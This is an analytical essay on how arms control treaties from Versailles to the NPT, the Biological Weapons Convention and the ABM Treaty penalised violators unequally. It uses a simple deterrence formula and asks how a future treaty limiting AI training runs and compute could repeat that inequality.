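# Unequal penalties for breaking arms control treaties, and how an AI treaty could repeat them

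## How arms control treaties respond to violations

In an arms control treaty, states agree to limit how many weapons they hold, what kinds they build, or where they test or deploy them. Some treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, ban a whole class of weapon. According to *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), outright violations are rare, though even one can do lasting damage to a treaty. The consequences have depended a good deal on who committed the violation. Weaker states have faced sanctions, intrusive inspections and, in Iraq's case, invasion. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have mostly faced protests or the other side's withdrawal from the treaty.

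No treaty in force caps AI development, but researchers have proposed several, and most of them would limit the things that are hardest to hide, namely training runs and hardware. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and a treaty could ban runs above a set total or allow them only under inspection. A very large run needs thousands of specialised chips working together in a cluster, which takes up buildings and a great deal of electricity, so states could also agree to declare clusters above a certain size or shut them down. Governments might want such limits because they fear a rival's military lead, AI-assisted cyber or biological attacks, or a system that nobody can control. Few would stop while others carried on, so a limit is worth accepting only if the other parties keep it too, and the treaty's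 response to cheating matters as much as the limit.

### Four steps from suspicion to penalty

A penalty is a loss that a party suffers because it broke the treaty. A violator is penalised only if all four steps are completed: someone detects the breach, an authorised body makes a compliance finding (a decision on whether the party broke the treaty), states decide on a penalty, and states carry it out.

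A treaty's obligations can be unequal even before enforcement begins. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most of its members to make or acquire nuclear weapons. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Jakob and Klymova, 2025) explains that these members must also conclude safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, have no such duty. A nuclear weapons programme in Brazil would therefore be the gravest possible violation of the treaty, while one in France does not violate it. Even if the ban were enforced impartially, enforcement would fall only on the states without recognised nuclear status.

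Detecting violations depends partly on "national technical means", the satellites, radars and other sensors that a state runs for itself. Few governments own such equipment, and those with satellites choose where to point them and which images to share. Ifft, a former deputy director of the American On-Site Inspection Agency, writes in *Witness for the Prosecution* that the United States is far ahead of every other country in these capabilities. He wonders how a state such as Bolivia could reach its own view of technical claims about Iran. In the 1970s France proposed supplying international organisations with good satellite imagery, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not support the idea and it was not adopted. The IAEA has a large inspectorate, but Revill and colleagues point out that other actors, not the agency, historically detected the significant breaches of its comprehensive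 safeguards agreements.

Great powers can still be monitored. The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other very closely, and negotiators can choose to narrow the gap in monitoring ability for other states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force, provides for 337 monitoring facilities around the world and a data centre in Vienna that helps any member with technical analysis at no charge. This works for explosions because they shake the ground, but chemical weapons production is harder to detect from a distance because a nerve agent plant can look much like a pesticide plant from above.

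The next step, deciding whether the evidence shows a violation, is openly political. Technical staff supply facts, but Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues stress that states, alone or together, determine non-compliance. Revill and colleagues list the power of the states that raise the concern among the factors that influence the outcome. The United States has long resisted giving this decision to anyone else. During negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, it wanted to rule out votes in the treaty's governing body on "whether a Party is complying". *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* (Dorn and Scott, 2000) traces that wording through successive drafts until the eve of adoption. The final text lets the conference of members review compliance, but the United States continued to hold that each state decides for itself. In practice, this favours states with the means to investigate.

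Courts have offered little help. The Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice, arguing that they had failed to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Only the United Kingdom both belonged to the NPT and had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction (Dunworth 2019, *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*). The Court dismissed that case too in 2016, because it saw no evidence that a dispute it could judge existed at the time of filing, and so it never ruled on whether the nuclear powers had negotiated in good faith.

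Very few disarmament treaties attach specific penalties to specific violations. Dorn and Scott attribute this above all to the major powers, which have preferred to respond case by case. This lets them avoid penalizing friendly states. Some treaties do list possible penalties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members may suspend a violator's rights and privileges, such as its vote or its right to request a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site), and may recommend collective measures, including sanctions. The IAEA's governing board can cut off technical assistance and ask for nuclear materials back, but this mainly affects states that need the assistance, since states that supply it have little to lose.

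Individual governments have to carry out sanctions, because no treaty organisation has customs officers or a navy. The sanctions such an organisation recommends are voluntary, so each member decides whether to restrict its own banks and exporters. A large economy loses very little by sanctioning a small one, but a government has strong reasons to delay or ask for exemptions when the target buys a tenth of its country's exports or guarantees its defence. The same sanction may also hurt a large economy less, because it has more alternative suppliers and customers.

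### Reciprocal, collective and unilateral enforcement

Enforcement covers whatever states do after a violation to stop it, reverse it or penalise it. The oldest form is reciprocal: the other parties suspend or end their own obligations towards the violator. Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, allows this after a "material breach". A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit, or breaks a rule essential to the treaty's "object or purpose". Late declarations and faulty data would not normally qualify. Ifft describes these as so widespread that a strict rule would catch many countries, including the United States.

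If one state materially breaches a two-party treaty, the other may suspend or terminate it. In a treaty with many parties, the other parties can do this by unanimous agreement. A state acting alone may only suspend the treaty, and only if the breach specially affects that state or radically changes every party's position regarding further performance. Dunworth considers the last threshold very high and also identifies a political obstacle. Treaties on weapons of mass destruction serve an interest that all members share. Ending one because a single member cheated would sacrifice that interest, since if one state secretly made nerve agent, the others would not become safer by making it too.

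Reciprocity also requires that the state responding to a violation be able to do what the treaty prohibited. When the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, it regained the right to build missiles that Russia had reason to worry about. A state with no missile industry would have regained a right it could not use. This kind of enforcement can work quite well between states of nearly equal strength, but it gives a weak state almost no leverage over a strong one.

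Collective enforcement runs through an international body, usually in steps of increasing severity. A party that suspects a violation first asks for clarification, and the suspected state has ten days to answer under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or two under the test-ban treaty. Later steps may include a group of experts, an inspection, a demand for remedy by a deadline, the loss of membership rights and, for grave cases, referral to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can bind every UN member. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39). It may then order sanctions or authorise force. It has used these powers against weapons programmes, to impose sanctions on North Korea and to disarm Iraq in the 1990s.

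The final step in escalation is action by the UN Security Council, which any permanent member can veto. A substantive decision needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if a permanent member votes against it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and in a related case involving regional bodies, but not from decisions under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions. A permanent member accused of breaking a treaty may therefore veto sanctions against itself or an ally. Dorn and Scott call the Council "virtually useless" in such cases, and nearly two decades later Revill and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in milder words. The threat of a veto can also block action without a vote, because diplomats seldom draft resolutions they know will fail.

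The remaining option is unilateral enforcement, in which a state acts by itself, and it has much effect only if that state is strong. Without special justification, a state may end aid, refuse visas or, where no agreement forbids it, stop trading. It may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would be illegal if they were not a response to an earlier illegal act. A tribunal confirmed the right to take countermeasures in 1978, in a dispute over air services in which the United States had acted against French flights after what it saw as a French breach. Under Article 51 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), countermeasures must be "commensurate with the injury suffered". They may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or override peremptory norms, the few rules from which no state may depart.

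The law is unsettled on how far states may use countermeasures in arms control. Dunworth notes that disarmament obligations are not on the list of duties that a state must keep honouring when it takes countermeasures, so suspending one may be lawful. But a ban on using a weapon arguably belongs to humanitarian law, which prohibits reprisals. If it does, a state attacked with gas could not claim a right to respond with gas. A country that builds a forbidden laboratory may wrong all the treaty's members without harming any one of them in particular, and the Articles leave open how far members in that position may go beyond measures that are lawful anyway.

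Military action is the most extreme form of unilateral enforcement. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues hold that the American and British invasion of Iraq in 2003 did not meet the conditions for self-defence. Fiji and the United States have the same legal right to take countermeasures and are under the same ban on force, but the United States can do much more to a violator, and other states can do much less to the United States if it oversteps.

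### When a violation does not pay

A simple inequality shows how these weaknesses add up. Let G be what a state gains from a violation, p the chance that others detect it, q the chance that a penalty follows detection, and S what the penalty costs the violator. The violation does not pay if

G < p × q × S

Suppose a state would gain G = 30 from cheating, the chance of detection is p = 0.8, and the penalty is S = 100, with gain and penalty measured in the same units. If a penalty follows detection nine times in ten (q = 0.9), the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72, well above the gain, so the state does better to comply. If a penalty follows only one time in twenty (q = 0.05), the expected penalty is 4, and the state does much better to cheat. The expected penalty equals the gain at q = 0.375.

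Better verification, the collecting and checking of evidence on whether a party keeps its obligations, would not deter a violation in the second case. Even if p rose to 1, so that every violation was detected, the expected penalty would rise only from 4 to 5, still less than the gain. Relying on harsher penalties is also unrealistic, because S would have to exceed 750, twenty-five times the gain. Deterrence in this example depends almost entirely on what happens after detection, a question the American strategist Fred Iklé was already asking in 1961.

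q can be as low as 0.05 without any single step looking hopeless, because it combines the chances of the finding, the decision and the execution. If each has a 37 per cent chance of going through once the one before it has, the three together have about a 5 per cent chance. The values of p, q and S can all differ between violators of the same treaty. Under symmetric enforcement, the same violation would bring the same chance of a finding and a comparable loss, whoever committed it. In the example, a treaty with q = 0.9 for weak states and 0.05 for strong ones deters only the weak states.

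Among other things, the formula leaves out reasons for compliance that have nothing to do with penalties, and scholars disagree about how much penalties matter. Even governments that might seem indifferent to their reputation care about it. Dorn and Scott, writing before North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, observed that it had never admitted to ignoring the treaty and had produced a string of excuses while it kept inspectors out. Domestic law can also restrain a government. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges every member to make the forbidden activities a crime at home, so an official who takes part risks prosecution, at least where the courts are independent. If R is the combined deterrent effect of reputation and domestic law, the condition for compliance becomes G < p × q × S + R. For the state with q = 0.05, R would have to be more than 26 to make compliance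 the better choice. That is possible, but the treaty's penalties would then contribute very little to the result.

The calculation also leaves out false detections. In the early 1980s American officials alleged that "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia was a chemical warfare agent. A UN team reached no clear result, and academic researchers made a strong case that it was honey-bee droppings. States have less reason to comply if they can be penalized even when innocent. If the chance of a false detection is e, and a penalty follows it as often as it follows a true one, a compliant state faces an expected penalty of e × q × S. Deterrence then requires G < (p − e) × q × S. With e = 0.2 and q = 0.9, the limit on G falls from 72 to 54. A high q increases the harm from false detections, which is greatest for states that lack the satellites to rebut an accusation and the votes to block a penalty.

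## Unequal penalties from Versailles to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1919–1970

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned the country from having tanks, submarines and military aircraft. The victors of the First World War accepted no such limits, although the preamble to the military clauses presented German disarmament as a first step towards limiting the armaments of all nations.

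Inspectors and the press were fairly good at detecting German violations. From 1920 a commission of Allied officers inspected barracks and factories and found hidden weapons and plants that could still make munitions. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported that the German army was obtaining aircraft and shells from factories in the Soviet Union, and Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, repeated the charge in the German parliament. That month the Allies agreed to withdraw the commission, which left in January 1927. The League of Nations could still have ordered investigations by majority vote, but never did.

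The Allies had imposed one real penalty. In January 1925 they refused to leave the occupied zone around Cologne on schedule, citing Germany's disarmament breaches, and they stayed for another year. After that Britain wanted Germany to recover, partly for trade. France had occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, at great cost, and was reluctant to act alone again. When Hitler announced conscription in March 1935, the League's Council condemned him. Two months later, Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent the size of its own, including submarines. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, later told Parliament that campaigning for rearmament against Germany would have lost him an election. The breaches of 1935 were much graver than those of 1925, but by then Germany was strong enough to make a penalty dangerous.

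### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That January, the UN General Assembly had created an Atomic Energy Commission of Security Council members plus Canada and asked it how to eliminate atomic weapons and protect complying states from violators. The American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, based his proposal on a government study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he added mandatory inspection and the threat of sanctions.

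*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium and thorium. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. This would have made violations easier to recognise, because any plant that produced bomb material and was not run by the Authority would have been a violation, and inspectors would not have had to work out what its owner intended.

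Baruch named five offences: possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without a licence. The treaty would fix penalties for them in advance, but he left their severity to the negotiators. He also suggested that individuals could be punished, as at the Nuremberg trials.

Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, but he left the veto alone on all other subjects. His main argument was that a long debate in the Security Council could use up much of the warning time before a violator had a bomb. He estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing. But the Authority was to spread its plants around the world, and a state that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or even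 sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The United States would give up its weapons only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Then bomb manufacture would stop, states would dispose of existing bombs as the treaty required, and the Authority would receive full information on producing atomic energy. But control over uranium and thorium was to be among the Authority's earliest tasks, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines to foreign managers while American bombs still existed.

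Baruch's resolution of 5 December 1946, which Gromyko (1946) cabled to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, let the Commission decide when each stage was complete. The Commission decided by majority, and most of its members supported the American plan.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft convention that put disarmament first. It required the parties never to use atomic weapons, to stop making and storing them, and to destroy all stocks, which only the United States had, within three months of the convention taking effect. The draft called violations a grave international crime and gave each state six months to pass laws punishing them severely. It contained no inspection system, and it could take effect only after the Security Council had approved it and all five permanent members had ratified it. The text is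 reprinted in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Progress Publishers, 1986), a Soviet collection with partisan commentary.

Critics took this to mean that each government would punish its own violators, with no one to punish the government itself. According to *Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of 31 July in the Papers Past archive, Gromyko called this a misinterpretation because his plan presupposed sanctions by the Security Council. He also thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), gives his account some support, since it records that on 19 June he had also proposed a committee to work out methods of control and a system of sanctions. The Soviet Union therefore accepted penalties in principle, but only ones it could veto.

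The drafting committee's text provided that a wilful violator should have "no legal right, by veto or otherwise" to escape the consequences, but the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that members failed to agree on the words "by veto or otherwise". Other delegations had tried to find wording that would produce the same result without the word "veto", as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Gromyko replied that he objected to the substance. On 30 December ten members, including Britain, France and China, voted for the report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

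The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto still applied. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), held on 14 February, Gromyko accused the Americans of trying to secure a monopoly and of continuing to make bombs to pressure other states. He agreed that violators "should not be left unpunished", but insisted that the Charter required the permanent members to be unanimous. He complained that dropping that rule meant assuming from the start that the great powers might be the first to cheat.

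That was a fair description of the American proposal but a weak objection to it. Few states other than the great powers could hope to build a bomb soon, and only the permanent members of the Security Council had a veto to lose. A system that presumes these powers will act in good faith can penalise only other states.

The Soviet Union had a better reason to worry about the voting. The Commission had just adopted the American plan with no votes against it. If penalties needed only a majority, states aligned with Washington could probably have found the Soviet Union in violation and authorised action against it, while a majority against the United States was much less likely.

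Enforcement would also have been unequal. According to Kihss's summary of the Commission's report, a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence, which could mean war. The United States could threaten a violator with atomic bombs, but during the early stages no other state could have made a similar threat against it. Abolishing the veto would have exposed all five permanent members to a decision against them, but enforcing that decision would not have been equally feasible against each.

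American officials feared the opposite outcome, in which the United States disarmed, the Soviet Union cheated, and a Soviet veto prevented any response. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, adds that Washington saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe at a time when the United States was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces. The United States would not give up the bomb without adequate controls.

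Different wording probably would not have saved the plan. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, and the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic" from the first day.

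In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a fuller control system, which Progress Publishers also reprints. An international commission with its own staff would inspect mines and plants periodically, and whenever it suspected a violation. States would keep their facilities and could freely research peaceful uses. Gromyko had already accepted that inspectors could work under majority rules. But the commission could only recommend punishments to the Security Council. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

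### Iklé's question about what follows detection

In the 1950s, negotiations turned largely to a nuclear test ban, and much of the argument was about whether monitors could detect a secret explosion. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *After Detection*, Iklé (1961) argued that this left out half of the problem, which was what to do after detecting a violation. Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains the article's reasoning and assesses how well it had aged.

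Iklé argued that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a government from cheating if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and he doubted that sanctions would last without military measures to back them up.

He divided the military measures into restorative and punitive ones. With a restorative measure, the injured state returns to its position before the treaty, for instance by resuming the tests it had given up. Iklé thought this a poor deterrent, and the earlier condition for deterrence, G < p × q × S, shows why. If the response merely cancels the gain, the penalty S equals the gain G, and the condition becomes G < p × q × G, which no probabilities p and q can satisfy.

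With G = 30, p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the violator's expected loss from restoration is only 21.6, so it still gains 8.4 on average. To deter it, the response would have to inflict a loss of more than about 41.7. Iklé therefore wanted injured states to treat the violation as evidence of hostile intent and build up their forces until the violator was worse off than before it cheated.

States that respond this way must make what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and accepting a more dangerous arms race. A democratic government has to persuade voters to bear both, using evidence that the public will accept as authoritative and impartial. Baldwin's remark about losing an election describes much the same problem. The government may also value other policies towards the violator more than punishing a past breach. Iklé put little trust in world opinion, because "memory is so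 short". He thought international organisations could help to sustain the will to punish, though a violator could also exploit their weaknesses.

The remedy also depends on the injured party being able to afford an arms race. Iklé was writing about a confrontation in which the United States could make Soviet cheating expensive by spending more on weapons. A small country could not do this to either superpower. Roberts adds that a violation may threaten only a few of a treaty's members, a problem that grew as treaties gained members. For example, Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. If most members do not feel threatened, enforcement falls to the few powers with the means and the interest, above all the permanent members of the Security Council. Roberts notes that Iklé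 hardly anticipated the Council's role.

### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had joined the United States and the Soviet Union in testing nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on disarming themselves, but they found it easier to agree that other states should not acquire nuclear weapons. They drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so a country that first tested later cannot qualify.

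Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping a non-nuclear state acquire them. These states may still build and test as many weapons as they like, and may station them on an ally's territory if they keep control, as the United States did in West Germany. Article II bars all other members from receiving nuclear weapons, making them or seeking help in making them.

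Article III requires non-nuclear members to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The original non-nuclear members had to begin talks with the agency within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the resulting agreements had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. All members must insist on safeguards when they export nuclear material to non-nuclear states. To soften the contrast with their own exemption, the United States and Britain promised in 1967 to open their civilian facilities to safeguards voluntarily, except those with direct significance for national security.

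Article VI contains the main duty concerning the nuclear powers' own arsenals. It commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament. In 1967 Mexico proposed a more specific clause that listed a complete test ban, an end to weapons production and the elimination of stockpiles, but the final text dropped that list. Article VI sets no deadline or penalty, and it assigns no body to judge whether a state has negotiated in good faith. The Marshall Islands sought a ruling on that question but failed to obtain one.

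Article X allows any member to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. The wording is the same for every member, but the effects differ. Withdrawal would free a nuclear power mainly to spread weapons to others, which it has seldom wanted to do. A non-nuclear state would gain the right to build its own weapons, but it would have to notify a Council where each of the five nuclear powers can now veto a decision and it cannot.

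The NPT contains no penalty clause. Enforcement relies on Article XII.C of the IAEA's 1956 statute, which predates the treaty. Under that article, inspectors report non-compliance to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it at once and reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board makes such findings by simple majority, and no member has a veto. Any binding sanction must then come from the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto it.

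The NPT system is close to what the Soviet Union proposed in 1947, when it called for international inspectors but wanted states to keep their own facilities, with majority votes on control and a veto over punishment. Baruch's central demand, to end the veto on punishment, was gone, as was his idea of international ownership. According to an IAEA article, the planners of 1946 would not have trusted a system like the NPT, even in a world without nuclear weapons, because it leaves states in charge of plants they could convert to making bombs. The IAEA Board has since referred several cases to the UN Security Council, all involving states without recognised nuclear status.

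### What the bargain achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their weapons research and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before it joined in 1991. The treaty plausibly helped, because a government that might have built a bomb out of suspicion that a neighbour was building one could rely on inspections instead. Members were also promised access to peaceful nuclear technology.

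The NPT's share of the credit is harder to judge. States with little interest in nuclear weapons had the least to lose by joining, which partly explains the low rate of proliferation among members. American alliances gave countries such as West Germany and Japan another source of protection, and in the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan directly to stop their programmes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. Still, the treaty gave governments a legal basis for inspections and for objecting to suspicious exports, which American pressure alone would not have provided.

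India refused to sign largely because the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone else. In 1965 the General Assembly had called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear states, but that balance is hard to find in the final text. World stockpiles grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 to well over 60,000 in 1986. They have since fallen to about 12,000, through agreements and decisions that Article VI may have encouraged but did not specify. No nuclear power has faced a penalty under the NPT for the earlier growth.

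Defenders of the bargain reply that the nuclear powers would not have accepted a stricter duty in 1968, and that most countries are safer if their neighbours have no bomb, whatever the five nuclear powers do. Both points are reasonable and explain why so many states joined an unequal treaty, but they do not show that the inequality was meant to last. It is nonetheless very difficult to remove, because an amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the treaty. The NPT also required its members to decide after twenty-five years whether it should continue, which gave non-nuclear members a chance to demand faster disarmament as a condition of renewal. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, in return for political commitments that carried no penalty if broken.

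## Soviet, Russian and American treaty disputes, 1972–2026

In the spring of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two treaties with different remedies for cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention, which was open to all states, allowed a member that suspected a violation to complain to the UN Security Council. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which was only between the two superpowers, set up a joint commission where each could question the other's conduct, and it let either side withdraw. The Soviet Union broke both treaties. It faced almost no penalty for violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but the dispute over the ABM Treaty ended with the Soviet Union dismantling a large radar station.

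### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. Britain then proposed a treaty that would have banned research and provided for on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions from the final text, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Cross (2021) notes that American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspections anyway. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory that grew anthrax could therefore be doing lawful vaccine work, and inspectors had no right to check whether it was.

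The Soviet Union ratified the Convention in 1975 but kept expanding its biological weapons programme, a violation that lasted nearly two decades. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. These worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and a supposedly civilian drug complex called Biopreparat.

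An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military microbiology laboratory. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax infects livestock, and some American scientists found the story plausible. In 1994, a team led by one of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

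The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union but never complained to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. The UN Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting might have applied, but the Council has seldom followed that rule.

No state used the complaint procedure until 2022, when Russia alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine and asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia had offered little evidence, so the result was not seriously unfair. But the United States was able to vote on whether to investigate its own conduct, as the Soviet Union could have done if a state had filed a complaint against it in 1980.

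Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme mainly from people who had worked in it, such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. But a National Defense University paper notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to know how the leadership made its decisions.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, banned offensive biological work. He also acknowledged that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Several other official statements from those years, read closely, admit neither an offensive programme nor a breach of the treaty. The Russian government now says it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*.

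In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their facilities to one another, starting with civilian sites, which teams visited in all three countries over the next two years. But the governments could not agree on terms for visiting military laboratories, the sites that mattered most in Russia, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. Western inspectors have still not seen inside Russia's main military laboratories.

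The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention brought embarrassment but no sanctions. In the 1990s the United States even paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, because it feared that other governments would hire them. The policy was sensible, but it did not deter future violators. Reciprocal enforcement did not work either. The United States could have left the Convention and made biological weapons again, but it had given them up partly because it had nuclear weapons, and it did not want them back.

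### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. Each superpower worried that the other might strike first if it could shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation. The treaty therefore banned nationwide defences and allowed each side only two defended sites, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one.

Radars were hard to regulate because a large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once, could either warn of an attack or guide interceptors. The negotiators therefore required new warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could not track warheads flying over the interior.

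In the summer of 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a radar of this type near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory, according to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018).

The Soviet Union probably chose the unlawful site for its Krasnoyarsk radar mainly to save money. A lawful site near Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building on permafrost with no roads or railways nearby. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) cites two former Soviet experts who wrote that economic considerations had settled the choice. According to Koch and colleagues, Soviet officials expected the Americans to find the radar quickly but to treat it as a technical lapse. So near-certain detection did not deter the violation,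 because the Soviet leadership did not expect a serious response.

The United States raised the matter in the joint commission that year. Soviet delegates answered that the radar would track satellites, which the treaty allowed, and they publicly maintained this for years. In the commission, they eventually had to concede that it would track satellites poorly, according to Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*. Three members of the US Congress visited the site in 1987, found the radar poorly suited both to tracking satellites and to guiding interceptors, and concluded that it was meant for early warning.

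American officials agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about how dangerous it was. Some in the Defense Department thought it could help run a nationwide missile defence. Podvig and Woolf consider its military significance questionable. They also note that President Reagan had just announced a missile defence plan that was itself incompatible with the treaty, and that accusing the Soviet Union of a violation helped his administration answer the plan's critics.

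The American government demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar completely. In March 1987 it called compliance with past commitments "an essential prerequisite for future arms control agreements". Nine months later it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty while the radar was still standing. The United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) then declared that the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), an agreement on long-range weapons still under negotiation, was impossible while the radar existed. It also threatened to declare a material breach. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that such a declaration would have prepared the legal ground for ending the ABM Treaty.

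The Soviet offers became more generous as the pressure continued:

| Date | Soviet offer |
|---|---|
| From October 1985 | Stop construction if the United States stopped work on its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain |
| May 1988 | Dismantle the radar's equipment if both sides promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty |
| September 1988 | Turn the site into an international centre for peaceful space research |
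| September 1989 | Dismantle the radar without conditions |

The Soviet leadership had considered the second offer well before making it. In a November 1987 memorandum, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) suggested it as "a measure of last resort", with a ten-year promise from both sides. In October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" and had made Washington wary of further agreements (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

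Demolition of the radar began in 1990, and by February 1993 the larger building was down from nineteen storeys to five. The Soviet Union lost the radar, had to admit the violation publicly, and was left with the gap in its early-warning network that the radar was supposed to close. In 1990 the United States relaxed its condition for signing START, requiring only that the demolition had made reasonable progress, and the two sides signed in July 1991.

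This is the best evidence in the record that reciprocal pressure can change a great power's behavior. The Soviet Union gave up a radar it had built because of pressure from an adversary that could not have forced it to, without a Security Council vote or economic sanctions. In the notation used earlier, the gain G was small, since the radar mainly saved money. The penalty S was the possible loss of START and perhaps of the ABM Treaty, both of which the Soviet leadership valued. The chance of a penalty, q, rose as the United States repeated its demand for six years under two presidents.

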